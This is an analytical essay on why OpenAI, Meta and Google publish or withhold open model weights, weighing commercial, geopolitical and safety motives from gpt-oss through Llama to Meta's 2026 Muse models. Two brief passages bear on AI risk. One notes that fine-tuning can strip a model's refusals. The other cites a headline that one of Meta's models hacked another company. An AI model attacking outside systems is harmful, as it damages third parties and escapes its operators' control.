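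OpenAI's most political reason was competition with China. On the day of the March announcement, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that a balance of open and closed models was necessary for "U.S.-led democratic AI to prevail over CCP-led authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published with the models, described AI models as "a form of soft power" and predicted that the country with the most widely used models would shape the standards others followed. It argued that free American models would give undecided countries, which it called "swing states", a reason to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI".

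At the launch, Altman said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values", but did not mention China. He was more direct later that month, when he told CNBC that without OpenAI's release the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was one factor in the decision but not the only one.

This reason warrants some scepticism, because it was also a convenient argument to make in Washington. OpenAI presented gpt-oss as a response to the White House's new AI Action Plan, which praised open-weight models. In January the company had stressed the need to stop "adversaries and competitors" from taking American technology, and Rao thought it was now "talking out of both sides". That is a little unfair, because the January statement was about the most capable models, and OpenAI kept those closed. It is odder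 that OpenAI declined to compare the general performance of gpt-oss with that of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models, and left those tests to others, when developers choosing between American and Chinese models would have wanted the results.

Altman's remark to CNBC suggests that the political and commercial reasons overlapped. In OpenAI's account, a developer in Brazil or Indonesia who adopts a Chinese model weakens American influence, and OpenAI also loses a potential customer. Rao did not think the release was mainly a reaction to DeepSeek, but he thought OpenAI would lose "influence, goodwill, and community innovation" if it ignored developers who preferred open models.

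### What OpenAI has released since

OpenAI did not commit at the launch to a schedule for further open models. The next ones were specialised. On 29 October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, two fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how a developer can give the model a written policy and have it judge whether content complies. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal information in text, and documented it in a model card (OpenAI, 2026). Other developers can use these tools to make their own products safer, but neither is a substitute for ChatGPT or the main API models.

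People kept using the original models. In April 2026, OpenAI's page on Hugging Face showed 7.35 million recent downloads of gpt-oss-20b and 4.34 million of gpt-oss-120b, compared with about 50,000 or fewer for each of the safeguard models. Download counts overstate the number of users, since one automated system can download the same file many times. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the adoption of open models, found that gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had reached roughly 17 to 20 times the adoption target for large models of their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 had fallen well short of its target.

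However, gpt-oss did not displace Chinese models overall. Alibaba's Qwen family still dominated adoption figures at the start of 2026, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights. Mozilla found that seven of those eight were Chinese.

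As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article about a Hugging Face report, lists the main original American open models with more than 100 billion weights from the first seven months of the year, all from Thinking Machines Lab, Nvidia and Arcee AI. OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November includes GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6, but no open-weight model. In August 2026, OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of its new chip (*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*), perhaps because outsiders can run the same model on other chips and compare.

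The geopolitical argument does not easily explain why OpenAI has gone so long without updating gpt-oss. If OpenAI released free American models to keep undecided countries from building on Chinese ones, it would have needed to keep updating them, because Chinese developers released much larger models throughout 2026. The commercial explanation has a similar problem, since a bank that adopted gpt-oss in 2025 would presumably like a newer version by now. But OpenAI would have to weigh that demand against the sales it might lose by giving away a model closer to the ones it was charging for.

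## Why did Meta give Llama away?

Meta earns almost all its money from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, so it could publish language models without giving up much revenue. Between 2022 and 2024 it went from sharing models with approved researchers to offering them to almost anyone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the public that open models were good for developers and made AI safer. He told investors that they would lower Meta's costs and help it hire. But while making these arguments, he also said that Meta might keep a future model to itself.

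| Model | Date | Weights in the largest version | Who could download that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers, for non-commercial use |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 65 billion | Approved researchers, for non-commercial use, until it leaked |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 70 billion | Anyone, though the largest companies needed Meta's permission |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 70 billion | As for Llama 2 |
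| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | As for Llama 2 |

### Models for researchers

OPT was Meta's imitation of GPT-3, which OpenAI had not published, and had the same number of weights. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) complained that only a few rich laboratories could study such models properly, which slowed work on problems such as bias and toxic output. Meta offered the full model to universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. It published most of the smaller versions outright, along with its code and a logbook of the day-to-day training.

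The technical paper, *OPT* (2022), adds an environmental reason. Laboratories that used Meta's model would not have to train their own. Meta's researchers estimated that training it had emitted the equivalent of 75 tons of carbon dioxide, or about twice that including experiments and downtime, compared with 500 tons for GPT-3.

These reasons are easy to believe, partly because Meta had little to lose. OPT repeated itself, followed direct instructions badly and produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did. Its developers called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". Still, Joelle Pineau, one of Meta's research leaders, acknowledged a lot of interest inside the company in using OPT commercially, according to BINUS University's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* (2022). By late July, Meta had approved 668 of the more than 4,500 people and institutions that had asked for the full model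 (Meta, 2022).

### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta followed much the same plan in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. The licence again ruled out commercial use, according to The Stack. Someone posted a copy on the message board 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for access. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called the release a terrible idea. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta said it would continue its open research.

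In June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), who led a subcommittee on technology, wrote to Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak and seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand. For example, they said, ChatGPT would refuse to write a note in which the sender poses as someone's son and asks for money, but LLaMA would write it.

The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, a finished product, to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was a base model meant for researchers. But once copies circulated, people could use LLaMA for whatever they liked. The senators noted that some had already used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder.

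They did not ask for a ban on open models. They accepted that open access helps outsiders find and fix faults, and they worried that a few large companies might otherwise dominate AI. They also asked whether Meta had considered limiting researchers to an API or a restricted environment that Meta controlled. An API would have been enough for many tests of bias and toxicity, though not for all research.

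Zuckerberg declined to comment, but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science, according to VentureBeat. Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 and no longer limited access to researchers.

### Llama 2 and its licence

Meta released Llama 2, including versions fine-tuned for conversation, on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, not counting people who downloaded the leaked copy. A week after the release, Zuckerberg told investors that the adoption of even a research version had "really spurred us to go do Llama 2" (Meta, *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call*, 2023).

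Llama 2's licence had an unusual term requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to make a separate agreement with Meta before using the model. *Meta 2Q'23 Earnings Update*, from the investment blog MBI Deep Dives, interpreted this as a way to stop Meta's main competitors from using the model for free. Zuckerberg gave a narrower explanation, saying that he expected Microsoft, Amazon and Google to resell Llama through their cloud businesses and thought Meta should get some of the revenue. Meta had no cloud business and did not plan to build one.

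Zuckerberg's explanation only partly accounts for the term. It accounts for a fee on cloud companies, but the threshold depended on a company's number of users, so the term would also have covered a large social network that had no cloud business and only wanted a chatbot for its own app. The blog's reading makes more sense for such a company.

That July the Open Source Initiative objected that Llama 2 was not open source, because Meta restricted how people could use it. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* describes the objection. Meta kept using the term. The distinction mattered because a genuine open-source licence would have let Microsoft resell the model, and rivals build on it, without asking Meta.

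### What Zuckerberg told investors

Investors wanted to know why Meta was spending so much on models and then giving them away. Zuckerberg gave his fullest answer on 1 February 2024, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). He said Meta's strategy was to publish general infrastructure and keep its products proprietary. He counted Llama as infrastructure, along with PyTorch, an AI programming toolkit that Meta had developed and that had become an industry standard.

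Zuckerberg expected outsiders to make the models cheaper to run. Meta planned to have computing power equal to about 600,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, so even a small gain in efficiency would be worth a lot. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, that Meta would spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, and perhaps more than a hundred billion, so running the models 10% more efficiently would save it billions.

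Outsiders had already worked on quantising the first LLaMA, using the kind of compression OpenAI later used to fit gpt-oss on one chip. At four bits per weight, the largest LLaMA shrinks from 130 gigabytes to about 33. This supports Zuckerberg's claim that outsiders would improve the models. But they did this work while the official licence still forbade commercial use, so it doesn't show that Meta had to allow commercial use to get the benefit.

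Zuckerberg also wanted Llama to become a standard, so that Meta could easily adopt the tools other companies built to work with it. He often cited the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its server and data centre designs. Suppliers adopted the designs, volumes rose, prices fell and, by his account, Meta saved billions of dollars. The analogy is imperfect because Meta buys servers, and so benefits directly from lower prices, but makes Llama itself. Wider use of one version doesn't make the next cheaper to train, so Meta could gain only from what Llama's users invented or fixed.

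Zuckerberg told investors that open models also helped with recruiting, because researchers like to work on systems that many people use. In a private email in 2016, Sutskever had given the same reason for OpenAI's early openness. In April 2024, just after Meta released the smaller Llama 3 models, Zuckerberg said he expected them to "improve further from open source contributions", according to Meta (2024).

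Meta's apps brought in $133.0 billion in 2023, of which $131.9 billion came from advertising. If Meta had been selling its models, all these benefits might have been too small to justify publishing them. Zuckerberg argued that Meta's own data and the way it built AI into its apps would still set its products apart if everyone had Llama, and that other open models would be available anyway. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, had told investors in July 2023 not to expect a separate line of revenue from Llama. By April 2024 Meta had deals with nearly all the large cloud companies. Zuckerberg thought the income from these deals would grow as the models did, but he didn't know whether it would become significant.

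On these calls, Zuckerberg had to persuade investors that the spending would pay off, so he had reason to stress the commercial benefits, just as he had reason to stress the public ones elsewhere. His statements therefore don't show what he privately thought. But the commercial case is coherent, and he made it openly and repeatedly. It also explains why Meta behaved so differently from OpenAI, which would have undercut its own sales by releasing GPT-4's weights.

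### The case for open models in July 2024

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was nearly six times as large as any previous Llama model. Zuckerberg published an essay the same day, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He compared AI to operating systems, where free Linux had overtaken the proprietary versions of Unix that computer companies sold. He argued that open models were good for developers, for Meta and for the world, and safer than closed ones.

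Zuckerberg's case to developers was mostly practical. He stressed fine-tuning and control of data. OpenAI stressed the same things with gpt-oss a year later, which is good evidence that developers wanted them. He also warned against depending on a supplier that might change its model or its prices, and wrote that developers could run the 405B model for about half the cost of using a closed model such as GPT-4o.

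The saving would have depended on how much a developer used the model. At sixteen bits each, the model's weights take up 810 gigabytes, so holding them in memory requires eleven chips with 80 gigabytes each. At eight bits, six chips are enough. A company with constant traffic could spread the cost of those chips over millions of requests, but one with a few hundred requests a day would have done better to pay another company per token.

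Llama also gave developers only partial freedom from suppliers, since they still depended on Meta for the next version and had to trust that it would be open too. Zuckerberg seems to have understood the problem, because he wrote, as quoted in Entrepreneur, that Llama could become a standard only if it stayed open "generation after generation".

Zuckerberg was unusually personal about how Meta would benefit. He complained that Apple had taxed Meta's apps and blocked features Meta wanted to launch, and he did not want an AI company to have the same power. This is a convincing reason for Meta to build its own model, but not to publish it. His argument for publishing was that Llama would fall behind without a wide range of outside tools and improvements, which would not appear if only Meta used it. That is plausible, though Apple and Google had each built strong products on technology they kept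 to themselves.

He also argued that publishing Llama gave away little, because competitors would have models of similar quality. But in the same essay he predicted that Llama would be the most advanced in the industry from the following year. If he had been right, Meta would have been giving away a good deal more, so the argument best suited a company close behind the leader.

Sceptics thought Meta had embraced open source because it was late to AI and wanted to "blow open the field" with a powerful free model, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024). A good free model does make it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge for theirs. But Meta had published PyTorch and OPT before ChatGPT made language models a large business, which counts against the simplest version of this theory. Its most permissive releases, though, came afterwards, when it was trying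 to catch up with rivals.

Zuckerberg argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number" of companies, as quoted by Fortune (2025). Blumenthal and Hawley had conceded much of this a year earlier. A free model lets a university or a small company do things that would otherwise require OpenAI's permission. It does less to spread the power to make such models, because hardly anyone else could afford Meta's computers. Meta's licence also let it decide whether its biggest competitors could use Llama.

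### The safety argument

Zuckerberg's defence of open models on safety grounds is the most disputed part of the essay. He distinguished accidental harm, such as bad medical advice, from intentional harm. To argue that openness reduces accidental harm, he cited the history of open-source software, which is often more secure because many people can inspect the code and fix its faults.

Outsiders can't fix open models as easily as open-source software. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can read the faulty lines and correct them, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Open models do have the advantage that outsiders can test them more thoroughly than closed ones. Meta could then use what they found to improve the next version, and well-intentioned users would probably switch to it.

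Someone who wants to do harm will keep the old version or remove the safeguards from the new one. Patel had raised the second possibility with Zuckerberg in April. He imagined a model that could explain why an attempt to grow smallpox had failed, and asked what would stop someone from fine-tuning away the refusal if Meta trained the model to refuse. "That's true," Zuckerberg replied, and he agreed that it was an issue.

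He answered, in the interview and again in the essay, that widely available AI would let defenders keep attackers in check. In computer security, for example, he said someone with a weak AI would have less success against a system protected by a stronger one. He worried more about one untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than everyone else, and thought good open models were probably the best protection against this.

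Patel then asked how this would help against biological weapons. Zuckerberg said he was not sure that everything worked like computer security. He suggested leaving some knowledge out of a model's training, and conceded that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if others had no AI that could counter the threat. His case is weakest here, because a bank can install a software fix overnight, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes months even if the defenders have better AI. His argument is much stronger for fraud, misinformation and hacking, the dangers he thought most pressing, because defenders can respond to them quickly.

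In the essay he also argued that because models learn from the internet, they should be judged by whether they add anything dangerous to what people can already find with a search engine. That is a sensible test for a model like Llama 3.1, but a more capable model could fail it. He added that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal files small enough to fit on a thumb drive. Even if he was right about the spies, publishing a model gives it to everyone rather than to one government.

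### The conditions he set

In the April interview, three months before the essay, Zuckerberg told Patel, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." He said Meta would not release a model if it showed "some qualitative change" in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

Patel asked what kind of change he had in mind. Zuckerberg would not name one, saying the question was whether Meta could mitigate a bad behaviour once it appeared. He was optimistic that Meta could keep releasing its models for the foreseeable future. Patel wished Meta would write down in advance which capabilities would stop a release, as other labs had done. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point" about the most extreme risks, but said Meta was focusing on everyday harms such as fraud and violence. Meta first published such a document, its Frontier AI Framework, in 2025.

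Zuckerberg also had a commercial condition. Patel asked whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop if tests had shown it to be completely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. But if the model became "more of the product itself", and was no longer just infrastructure for Meta's apps, he said that publishing it would be "a trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think Meta had reached that point.

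He was less guarded elsewhere in the same interview. He said that Romans before the emperor Augustus had thought of peace as only a pause between wars. Zuckerberg thought investors were making a similar mistake about Meta by assuming that open source must be a phase before a company makes its technology proprietary. In February he had told investors that he expected openness to remain the right approach. Anyone who heard only these remarks, or read only the essay, could reasonably have thought Meta's policy was permanent.

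When Zuckerberg warned in July 2025 that superintelligence would bring new risks, Fortune contrasted the warning with the essay, but he was returning to a condition he had stated fifteen months earlier. The commercial condition was just as old, and Meta could invoke it once it started treating a model as a product, even if it hadn't found the model dangerous.

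## Why did Meta close its best models, then reopen some?

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception and rebuilt its AI division that summer. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out a year later, and Meta kept it closed. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark, three days after launching a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which stayed closed. Meta has cited safety as a reason for keeping its best models closed. But by then it also had sales of API access and subscriptions to protect, which had hardly been true of Llama.

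### Llama 4 and the new laboratory

The Llama 4 models that Meta released had open weights, like the earlier Llama models. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that critics alleged the training data contained the answers to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, which can raise a model's scores without making it more capable. A Meta executive replied that the claim was "simply not true", according to a Fortune article (2026) about a later model. But by then the Llama family had lost much of its standing. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a "middling reaction" from users and on independent rankings.

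Meta had also announced a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it used to teach the smaller ones, but it did not publish Behemoth with them. 0dev's *Meta Open-Sources Muse Spark 1.2 Amid Llama 4 Behemoth Release Delays* still described the model as delayed in August 2026, though the site is a weak source, since the same article wrongly says Meta had already published Muse Spark 1.2. Given the reception of the smaller Llama 4 models, Meta seems more likely to have held Behemoth back because it had turned out badly than because the company had begun to keep its best models closed.

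In June 2025, after what Fortune (2026) calls "the Llama 4 fiasco", Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Fortune reports that Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The unit offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Zuckerberg had told investors in 2024 that open models helped Meta hire, but that benefit was evidently not enough.

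### The letter of July 2025

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter about AI that would surpass people. He gave the risks of releasing models only two sentences, writing that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". Just before this he wrote that the benefits should be shared "as broadly as possible", and just after it that a free society requires Meta to empower people as much as it can.

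In the letter, Zuckerberg did not say that Meta would stop publishing weights, and he named no danger, test or model that would determine whether it did. He had made a similar exception in an April 2024 interview, for a model whose abilities had changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible. In an essay that July, he had argued that openness made AI safer, but in the letter he cited safety only as a reason for caution about openness.

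The letter also describes a different way of sharing AI. Zuckerberg addressed the 2024 essay largely to developers, but he doesn't mention them in the letter. He promises everyone a "personal superintelligence" that "knows us deeply", and he expects Meta to deliver it through its own products, including glasses. People can use such an assistant without having its weights. The assistant would also be a product itself, and Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Meta would have less reason to publish a model of that kind.

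On Meta's earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg told investors that his thinking about open source had not particularly changed. He said Meta had always published some models and kept others, and he expected it to keep doing both. He repeated the concern about safety and added two reasons for caution that are not in the letter. He said some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and Meta was unsure whether publishing those would mainly help its competitors.

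His claim that Meta's policy hadn't changed is only half right. Meta had never promised to publish everything, but with each of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 it had published the largest model it announced as finished. The argument about size is as weak as it was when OpenAI made it about GPT-3, since hosting companies can rent out large models. Meta later published a model with twice as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. The worry about competitors is easier to believe, since Google can use a model that is too big for a small company.

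### Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, after nine months of development under the codename Avocado. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called keeping it closed a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. But Meta hoped to open-source future versions, according to Quartz (2026), and Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

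*Life After Llama* reports that developers who had built on Llama were worried. They could keep the Llama models they had, but the successor was available only through Meta. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Llama needed to stay open, and these developers had relied on it staying open.

The letter's safety concern about superintelligence does not fit Muse Spark well, because the model trailed its competitors in coding. Meta acknowledged that gap, and a Meta executive told Axios that the model was not a new state of the art (*Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026). It did lead in a few areas, including HealthBench Hard, a test of answers to medical questions, where it scored 42.8% against 40.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

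Six months later Meta published the weights of a newer version, which it had given extra safety training. If Muse Spark was too dangerous to publish in April, its successor should have been at least as dangerous in October, unless the extra training made it safer. The delay could partly reflect the time this training took. However, fine-tuning can undo that sort of training, so it would be a weak reason to decide that a dangerous model was now safe to publish.

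Zuckerberg gave a more mundane explanation in August 2026, saying that Meta would resume releasing some open models now that the new laboratory was operating. A team that has rebuilt its methods from scratch may reasonably want to finish a working product before preparing one for outsiders. It may also want to keep those methods from rivals while it is behind.

### The August essay and Muse Glimmer

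On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argued in a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, that the main danger was the concentration of control over AI. He wrote that others in the industry thought AI so dangerous that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". He answered that, historically, trusting an absolute power to be benevolent had not led to safe or good outcomes. In an interview about the essay, he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discussed, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*.

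He had made much the same argument in 2024, but the timing was more awkward now. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported in its headline that the essay came out days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Zuckerberg did propose a check on Meta's own decisions, an independent board that would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them.

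If concentrated control is the greatest danger, a company should presumably be most willing to publish its strongest model, because that model gives its owner the most power. Zuckerberg answered that everyone should have "free or affordable access" to Meta's tools, with an auction to set the price of computing for paying users. He also wanted personal agents (AI programs that carry out tasks for their users) to have a private mode in which even Meta could not see the user's information.

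Those promises would give people some of what they get from running a model at home, above all privacy, but not control, because Meta could still change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the essay warned about the balance of power if laboratories that build AI for companies and governments took the lead. Power would also be rather concentrated if billions of people depended on an assistant run by Meta, even if each of them could use it cheaply.

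Meta released Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence on the day of the essay. The model has 30 billion weights and can run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta had trained it by distillation, with Muse Spark as the teacher. Meta used a similar method for the smaller Llama 4 models, with Behemoth as the teacher. Distillation suits a company that wants to publish something useful while keeping its best model closed, because the small model picks up only some of the large one's abilities.

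That day Meta also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Nolan described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market. Readers of the announcement could fairly have concluded that Meta was about to publish its best model again.

Outsiders suggested several motives. Nolan thought Meta might be trying to regain momentum after releasing models that fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to win political support by offering an American alternative to Chinese open models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* said Meta had "read the room", as businesses faced rising bills for running AI and wanted control of their models. These are guesses, but they could all be true. A company that trails in sales of closed models gives up less by publishing one, and may gain more attention.

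### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

By the time Meta kept its promise, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer its best model. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wang called it the company's biggest jump in performance so far and competitive with Claude Fable 5.1. Meta had not decided whether to publish the new model's weights. On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder and the more powerful Muse Wonder Full, and three days later it published Muse Spark Open, a version of 1.2.

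| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Closed at launch; a version became Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Closed at launch, with no decision on opening them |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | October | Open, Muse Model License |

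Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced that customers could use Muse Wonder through Meta's API and its coding tool, Muse Code. Only Muse Code subscribers could use Muse Wonder Full. Meta also planned to add Muse Wonder to its personal agent, Muse, starting with subscribers. AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) noted that subscriptions to the agent could be a lucrative way to recoup Meta's spending on AI. Unlike Llama, Meta sold Muse Wonder directly, and free copies would have competed with it.

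When Muse Spark Open came out, Wang said "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models" because of "both safety and capabilities" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). Meta still intended to keep publishing good open models. Wang thought that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that those should be American.

It isn't clear what Wang meant by "capabilities". He may have meant that a more capable model can do more harm, in which case the word adds little to "safety", or that Meta's most capable models are too valuable to give away.

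His rule also depends on how a model ranks among Meta's own, rather than on what it can do. If Meta launches something much stronger next year, Muse Wonder will no longer be one of its most powerful models, though its ability to help a hacker won't have changed. Waiting is still defensible on safety grounds, because it gives banks and software companies time to use the stronger model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have a free copy of it. But Meta's motives are hard to work out, because the same delay also makes commercial sense. Customers will pay less for Muse Wonder once they can buy something better.

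Constantin thought Wang's policy was close to the opposite of a remark Zuckerberg had made five weeks earlier. On the podcast Sources, Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. The comparison is probably a little unfair, because a company can release a model by selling access to it, as Meta did with Muse Wonder, and Zuckerberg seems to have been complaining about laboratories that kept their best models for themselves. But the remark shows how easily readers can take "release" to mean more openness than a company is offering.

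Muse Spark Open was weaker than Meta's best but strong for an American open model. It uses 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports Meta's own test results. Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, about twice the score of Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. It also beat every rival Meta listed, including Chinese models, on a test of choosing the right software tools for a task.

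On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 85 and two other Chinese open models also did better. This matters for both of Wang's reasons. Anyone who wanted a downloadable model to write malicious code could already get a stronger one, so publishing Muse Spark Open probably added little to that danger. Programmers also already had a good free model, so Meta was giving up fewer sales than it would have a year earlier.

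### The licence

Muse Spark Open comes with more conditions than Muse Glimmer. According to Riley, the Muse Model License lets developers adapt the model or build it into their own software without paying. But a company that rents out access to the model needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million in a 12-month period. Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open". The licence forbids military uses and uses in critical infrastructure, so the model is not open source in the strict sense.

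Llama's licence had set its limit at 700 million monthly users, which affected only a few giant companies. The new threshold is much lower but applies to a narrower kind of business. A bank with billions in revenue can run the model for its own staff without asking Meta, but a hosting company needs an agreement to rent it out once it has passed $20 million.

This is closer to the purpose Zuckerberg gave for the Llama licence in 2023, when he said that companies reselling Llama should share the revenue with Meta. The Chinese company Moonshot AI placed a very similar condition on hosts in its licence for Kimi K3, with the same $20 million figure, according to IntuitionLabs.

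The first prices suggest the condition may matter. The day after the release, *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosting companies, all charging $1.25 per million tokens sent to the model and $4.25 per million tokens it produced. Enterprise DNA's *Muse Spark 1.2* gives the same prices for Meta's closed version. Hosts of an open-weight model can normally undercut its developer and one another. Their agreements with Meta may have stopped these five from doing so, or they may have just copied Meta's price on the first day. If the agreements give Meta a share of the revenue, people who use Muse Spark Open through a host are paying Meta as well as for computing.

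### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act gives developers a modest legal reason to publish weights. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and for businesses that build on the model. It exempts free and open-source models from this requirement, but their developers must still meet others, such as publishing a summary of the training data.

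The exemption ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to do large-scale harm. The developer must then meet the same requirements as the developer of a closed model, including safety evaluations. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Meta has declined to sign the code of practice that explains how to comply.

The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token of text. A model with 42 billion active weights, like Muse Spark Open, would need 252 billion operations per token and pass the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. Developers have trained other recent models on roughly that much text, so Muse Spark Open could well be above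 the threshold.

Constantin argues that the exemption rewards Meta for releasing an open model while keeping a stronger one closed. That is true of Muse Glimmer if it falls below the threshold, because Apache 2.0 is an open licence. It is doubtful for Muse Spark Open, which may be too large and whose licence restricts hosting and certain uses. The Act gives Meta no reason to keep Muse Wonder closed. Meta would probably have the full set of duties for a model that powerful either way, so publishing the weights would save no paperwork and add little.

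### A return to Llama's policy?

Journalists have described Meta's move to reopen some models in different ways. *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (eWeek, 2026) described the August announcements as a return to the strategy that once set Meta apart. After the October release, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) called the move a reversal.

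Meta is publishing large models again, but in 2024 it published its best model, and now it publishes one that is a step or two behind. When Meta announced Llama 3.1 405B, anyone outside the largest companies could download it that day, and Meta was not selling a better one. Muse Spark Open came out about two months after the model it was based on, and by then Meta was selling both Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. OpenAI did something similar when it released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5.

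It is too early to call this a settled practice. Meta has published only two Muse models, one large and one small, both in the same year. Wang's "generally" allows exceptions in both directions, and Meta had still not decided about Muse Spark 1.3 when it last addressed the question in September. Its plans also changed quickly in 2026, since the model it promised to open in August was its best at the time.

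A better test will come when Meta replaces Muse Wonder. Muse Ember, which it launched in November, is not a replacement. Meta's *Muse Ember 1.1* (2026) compares that line with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, its competitors' cheaper models. If Meta publishes Muse Wonder's weights once it has a clearly stronger model to sell, releasing models one step behind its best will look like a policy. If it still keeps Muse Wonder closed, it will need to explain which of the model's abilities are too dangerous to publish, or admit that the model is still too valuable to give away.

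## Why does Google release Gemma but not Gemini?

Since February 2024, Google has published the weights of small models under the name Gemma while keeping its stronger Gemini models closed. Unlike OpenAI and Meta, it has not reversed its policy. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, until August 2026, has argued that criminals and hostile states could misuse a powerful open model and that nobody could recall it. That is a good reason for Gemma to lag behind Gemini, but a weaker one for never publishing an old Gemini model, a choice in which Google's commercial interests probably matter more.

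### Before Gemma

Google was once fairly open with its language models. In 2018 it published the weights of BERT, which helps computers interpret text, and in 2019 those of T5, which can translate and summarise. It then announced LaMDA, a model for conversation, in 2021 and PaLM, which had 540 billion weights, in 2022, but did not publish the weights of either.

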